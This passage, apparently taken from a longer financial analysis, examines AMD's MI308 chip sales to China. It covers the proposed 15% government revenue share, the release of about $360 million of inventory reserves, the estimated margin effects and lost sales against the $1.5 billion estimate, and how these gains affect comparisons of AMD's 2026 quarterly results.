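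AMD's fourth-quarter forecast had excluded the MI308, so sales of the chip made the quarter look stronger against expectations. GamesBeat's *AMD reports $10.3B in Q4 revenues, up 34% as AI drives sales* put revenue without the chip at $9.8 billion. AMD's own figures give $9.88 billion, just below the top of its forecast range. With the MI308, revenue was about $370 million above that range.

### The 15% arrangement and the rules of January 2026

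According to AMD's 10-K, US officials "expressed an expectation" in August 2025 that the government would receive 15% of the revenue from licensed MI308 sales to China. The government had not published a regulation requiring the payment when AMD filed the 10-K in early 2026.

On the fourth quarter's $390 million of sales, 15% would be about $59 million. In the 10-K's passages on the arrangement, AMD does not say whether it paid this amount. It describes the 15% as something officials wanted but had not set out in a published rule. Press accounts that describe a settled deal go further than AMD's filing.

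AMD warned investors that any request for a share of revenue could lead to litigation, raise its costs and help competitors that did not have to pay. It did not say what the litigation might be about. One obvious ground is the US Constitution's ban on export taxes, though the government could argue that a payment a company agrees to make is not a tax.

Two policy changes in January 2026 came too late to explain the fourth-quarter sales, since AMD's year had ended on December 27. The Bureau of Industry and Security made license applications for some chips bound for China eligible for case-by-case review, including chips much more powerful than the 2023 thresholds had allowed. The White House also put a 25% tariff on imports of certain advanced chips and gave the MI308 as an example. The tariff affects a chip made in Taiwan and sold to China only if the chip enters the United States on the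 way.

### How the reserve release worked

AMD's fourth-quarter profit also benefited from the release of about $360 million of its second-quarter charge, once it had licenses and buyers for the MI308. According to the 10-K, AMD records little or no cost when it sells goods it has already written down, which raises its gross margin.

The release leaves a net charge for the year of:

$800 million − $360 million = $440 million

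The net charge AMD reported for 2025 lowered its gross margin for the year by about 1.3 percentage points, to 50%. The effect on the data center business was larger. Its operating income rose only 3%, to $3.6 billion, although its revenue rose 32%. Without the net charge, operating income would have risen about 16%.

AMD included both the charge and the later release in its headline non-GAAP margin, which lowered the second-quarter figure and raised the fourth-quarter one. The fourth-quarter margin was 57%, but AMD also published a figure of about 55% that excluded the release and the MI308 sales, so investors could see how much of the improvement might not last.

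AMD did not disclose in the 10-K's discussion of the release whether the $360 million related only to chips it shipped in the fourth quarter or also to chips for early 2026. Its other figures provide a clue. AMD calculated that the MI308 sales and the release together added $430 million to gross profit:

- The sales brought in $390 million.
- The release added $360 million, for a total of $750 million.
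- The total exceeds the $430 million gain by $320 million, which must be the cost of the sales before the release.

Selling chips for $390 million cannot add more than $390 million to profit, even if the chips have no recorded cost. At least $40 million of the gain must therefore have come from something other than the fourth-quarter sales. The most likely source is the next batch of MI308s, about $100 million of which AMD expected to sell in the first quarter of 2026. If AMD had divided the release between the two quarters in proportion to sales, about $73 million of it would belong to the later chips.

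One difficulty with this explanation is that US accounting rules generally do not let a company raise the value of written-down goods before selling them. But the original charge covered "inventory and related" costs, which may have included expected losses on orders from suppliers. AMD could have reversed some of those losses if it found a use for the parts or settled with a supplier for less than expected. The release probably covered more than the fourth-quarter shipments, but AMD's figures do not show exactly what it included.

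The same calculation gives the MI308 a rough gross margin of 18%, based on costs of $320 million and sales of $390 million. AMD's average is more than 50%. Hu had said in May that the chip's margin was at the low end for AMD's data center GPUs, but 18% is also below the 47% implied by comparing the original charge with the lost sales. AMD may have cut its prices or spent more to finish the chips. A 15% payment to the government, if AMD made one and counted it as a cost of sales, could also explain the low margin. Without that payment, the margin would be about 33%. The low margin is not evidence that AMD paid, because the other explanations could also account for it.

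### The outcome against the $1.5 billion estimate

Subtracting the fourth quarter's $390 million from the $1.5 billion of sales that AMD had expected to lose in 2025 leaves about $1.1 billion:

| | Amount | Share of 2025 revenue | Share of data center revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated lost sales | $1.5 billion | 4.3% | 9.0% |
| Less fourth-quarter MI308 sales | $1.1 billion | 3.2% | 6.7% |

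The $1.1 billion is a reasonable estimate of AMD's lost sales only if AMD's original plan for the MI308 was right and the fourth-quarter sales replaced sales that AMD lost earlier in the year.

The second assumption is fairly safe. Su had said in May that very little of the $1.5 billion would fall in the fourth quarter, so most of the $390 million was outside the original plan for that quarter. Some of it may have been new demand, but AMD was probably selling chips it had built or ordered for the second and third quarters.

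The first assumption is much harder to check. AMD had expected to sell about $1.5 billion of MI308s, nearly all of it in two quarters. When it could ship again, it sold $390 million in one quarter and forecast $100 million for the next, about a third as much in total. Chinese demand may have been weaker than AMD thought. It is equally possible that the licenses covered only a few customers, that China discouraged purchases, or that buyers had turned to other chips while they waited. In the last case, the license requirement would have caused the fall in demand, and the original estimate could still have been right.

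AMD's forecasting record is weak evidence that $1.5 billion could instead have been too low. Its revenue was above the middle of its forecast range in all five quarters in the first table, and $1.5 billion could be too low if AMD planned MI308 sales as cautiously. But a company can be cautious in its published forecasts and optimistic in its internal plans.

The recovery also reduced the loss of profit. Assuming the blocked chips had a planned cost of $0.8 billion, the original shortfall in profit was $1.5 billion. According to its accounts, AMD recovered $0.43 billion in the fourth quarter, which reduces the shortfall to about $1.07 billion.

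Growth elsewhere in the company was much larger than any of these amounts. AMD's revenue rose by $8.9 billion in 2025, or 34%, to a record $34.6 billion. AMD credited the growth to its server and PC processors, game console chips and graphics cards, as well as the MI350 series. The restriction still noticeably reduced AMD's growth. With another $1.1 billion of MI308 sales, revenue would have risen about 39%.

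### MI308 sales and Chinese licenses in 2026

In February 2026, AMD included MI308 sales to China in a quarterly forecast for the first time since the license requirement. It expected about $100 million from them in the first quarter, out of total revenue of $9.8 billion. According to StatementDog's *超微半導體 (AMD) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*, a Chinese-language summary of the results call, this was the only MI308 revenue AMD forecast for 2026.

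The $100 million would be about $290 million less than MI308 sales in the fourth quarter. That drop would account for just over 60% of the roughly $470 million decline that AMD forecast in its total revenue from that quarter to the next.

AMD (2026) reported first-quarter revenue of $10.3 billion but did not give a figure for the MI308 in its results release. The total doesn't show whether MI308 sales reached $100 million, because revenue was more than $450 million above the middle of the forecast, and AMD could have exceeded its forecast range without selling any MI308s.

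The fourth quarter's MI308 gains also make the first quarter of 2026 look weaker than it was. Non-GAAP operating income fell 11% between the two quarters, from $2,854 million to $2,540 million. Without the $430 million from MI308 sales and the reserve release, the fourth-quarter figure would have been about $2,424 million, and operating income would have risen. It would still have risen with first-quarter MI308 profit excluded, even if AMD sold $100 million of MI308s that quarter and all of it was profit.

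By the second quarter, AMD mentioned the MI308 in its results release mainly to explain the previous year's numbers. AMD reported revenue of $11.5 billion and noted that the 2025 figures included the $800 million charge. It did not mention China in its forecast for the third quarter.

The charge and lost MI308 sales lowered AMD's results for the second quarter of 2025, which made its growth a year later look faster. Non-GAAP operating income rose 245%, but only about 82% if the charge is excluded from the 2025 figure. Data center revenue rose 107%. The increase would have been about 70% if AMD had made the $700 million of MI308 sales it expected to lose in the 2025 quarter.

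AMD's total revenue again passed the top of the forecast range in the third quarter of 2026, according to Blackwood's *AMD reports third-quarter revenue of $13.4 billion* (2026). Data center revenue nearly doubled from a year earlier, rising by about $4.2 billion to $8.5 billion. Kovar (2026), in *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand*, linked this growth to demand for server processors and Instinct GPUs. The increase was nearly three times the MI308 sales that AMD had expected to lose in all of 2025.

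Export records that a House committee released in November 2026 list approvals for Nvidia's H200 and another AMD accelerator, the MI325X, but mark these chips as not shipped. The records are not evidence of further MI308 sales. The MI325X is a different and much more powerful chip that already needed a license for China under the 2023 rule. AMD also earns no revenue from an approval until a customer takes delivery.
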